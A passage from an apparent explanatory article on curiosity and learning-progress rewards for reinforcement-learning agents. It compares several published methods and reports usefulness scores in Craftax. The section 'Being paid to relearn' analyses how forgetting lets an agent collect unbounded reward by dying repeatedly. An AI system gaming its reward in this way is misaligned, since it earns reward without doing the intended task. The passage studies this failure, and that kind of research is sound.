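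This seems closer to what designers want from curiosity than a reward for anything learnable. But the agent can receive the reward only after a run ends, and Elmoznino and colleagues say that the calculation becomes impractical for an agent that learns continuously. They also warn that the sequence model, which is trained on random behaviour, may predict badly once a curious agent seeks out unusual situations.

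### Being paid to relearn

The total progress reward an agent can earn from the game-over screen is limited only if its model doesn't forget the screen. Suppose each death lowers the model's prediction error on the screen from 1 to 0.5, and training on the rest of the game raises it back to 1 before the next death. The agent then earns 0.5 for every death, without limit. Hwang and colleagues found this kind of forgetting in RND, whose bonus for an unchanging opening screen rose during training.

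The sum no longer telescopes because the error rises while the agent is somewhere else, and a reward based on the latest observation leaves out that rise. The broader reward behind *Curiosity-Critic* would count the rise as a loss, because it covers every transition in the agent's history, but the version that is practical to compute would not. In this example, the critic would learn a baseline of 0.5, and the agent would again earn 0.5 per death.

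One partial remedy is to compare the current model with an older copy. One of the 24 rewards that Keller and colleagues tested is the copy's error minus the current model's error, where the copy follows the model slowly, over roughly 2,000 updates. If the current model's error on the game-over screen has risen while the copy's is still low, the next death earns a negative reward. This protection is lost if the deaths are far enough apart for the copy's error to rise too. It is also lost if the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, as Bhaskara and Wang do.

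These rewards also take more computation than plain surprise. LPM and noise subtraction take about the same amount, according to Hou and colleagues, and training several models to measure disagreement takes considerably more.

### Learnable is not the same as useful

The learnable half of the grid in *Curiosity-Critic* shows fixed patterns of random pixels. An agent that memorises all 450 has made as much progress as possible, but the patterns have no other use. A game-over screen is also easy to learn, and learning it does little to help the agent reach the door. The agent gets a progress reward for learning the patterns or the screen, just as it would for learning something it needs.

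Keller and colleagues come closest to measuring usefulness. They let agents explore without a task, then tested how much the resulting world models helped with one. They measured the average gain over learning the task from scratch, as a share of the score of an agent trained on the task. Plain prediction error gave a gain of 17.7%, disagreement 19.8% and RND 20.1%. The combination of per-episode and lifetime novelty from *Never Give Up* gave a larger gain than these three, 23.8%. CIG, which adds a correction for repetition to disagreement, gave only 10.7%.

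So the rewards designed to isolate learnable error had no consistent advantage. The environments had no television for an agent to get stuck watching, which probably helped the simpler rewards. The differences are averages over nine dissimilar settings, so the exact ranking shouldn't be given much weight.

The gap was larger in Craftax, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, an agent with a world model from *Never Give Up* scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. Keller and colleagues suspect that this reward's memory helps in a game where each achievement builds on earlier ones. The memory also makes a game-over screen count as new in every episode.

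### Deaths in these experiments

None of these papers appears to report how often its agents ended their own episodes. The grid in *Curiosity-Critic* has no fatal cells, and its agent never returns to a start state during a run. Elmoznino and colleagues tested agents on series of experiments in which nothing can die.

Players can die in Craftax, and the agents had a reason to avoid dying. Keller and colleagues trained each world model to predict whether the episode would continue, and the agent stopped counting rewards after the point where it expected the episode to end. Non-negative rewards therefore favoured survival. The reward based on an older copy of the model can be negative, so it could have had the opposite effect. The researchers compared the agents by their scores and didn't analyse deaths.

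Hou and colleagues tested LPM in a maze with lava, and they mention that too much curiosity can drive an agent into it. LPM and forward-model curiosity reached the goal about equally often, and both did much better than the other methods. If rewarding surprise had been leading agents into the lava, LPM should have had an advantage. But the success rate doesn't show whether failed runs ended in the lava or at the time limit, or whether the reward contributed to the failures.
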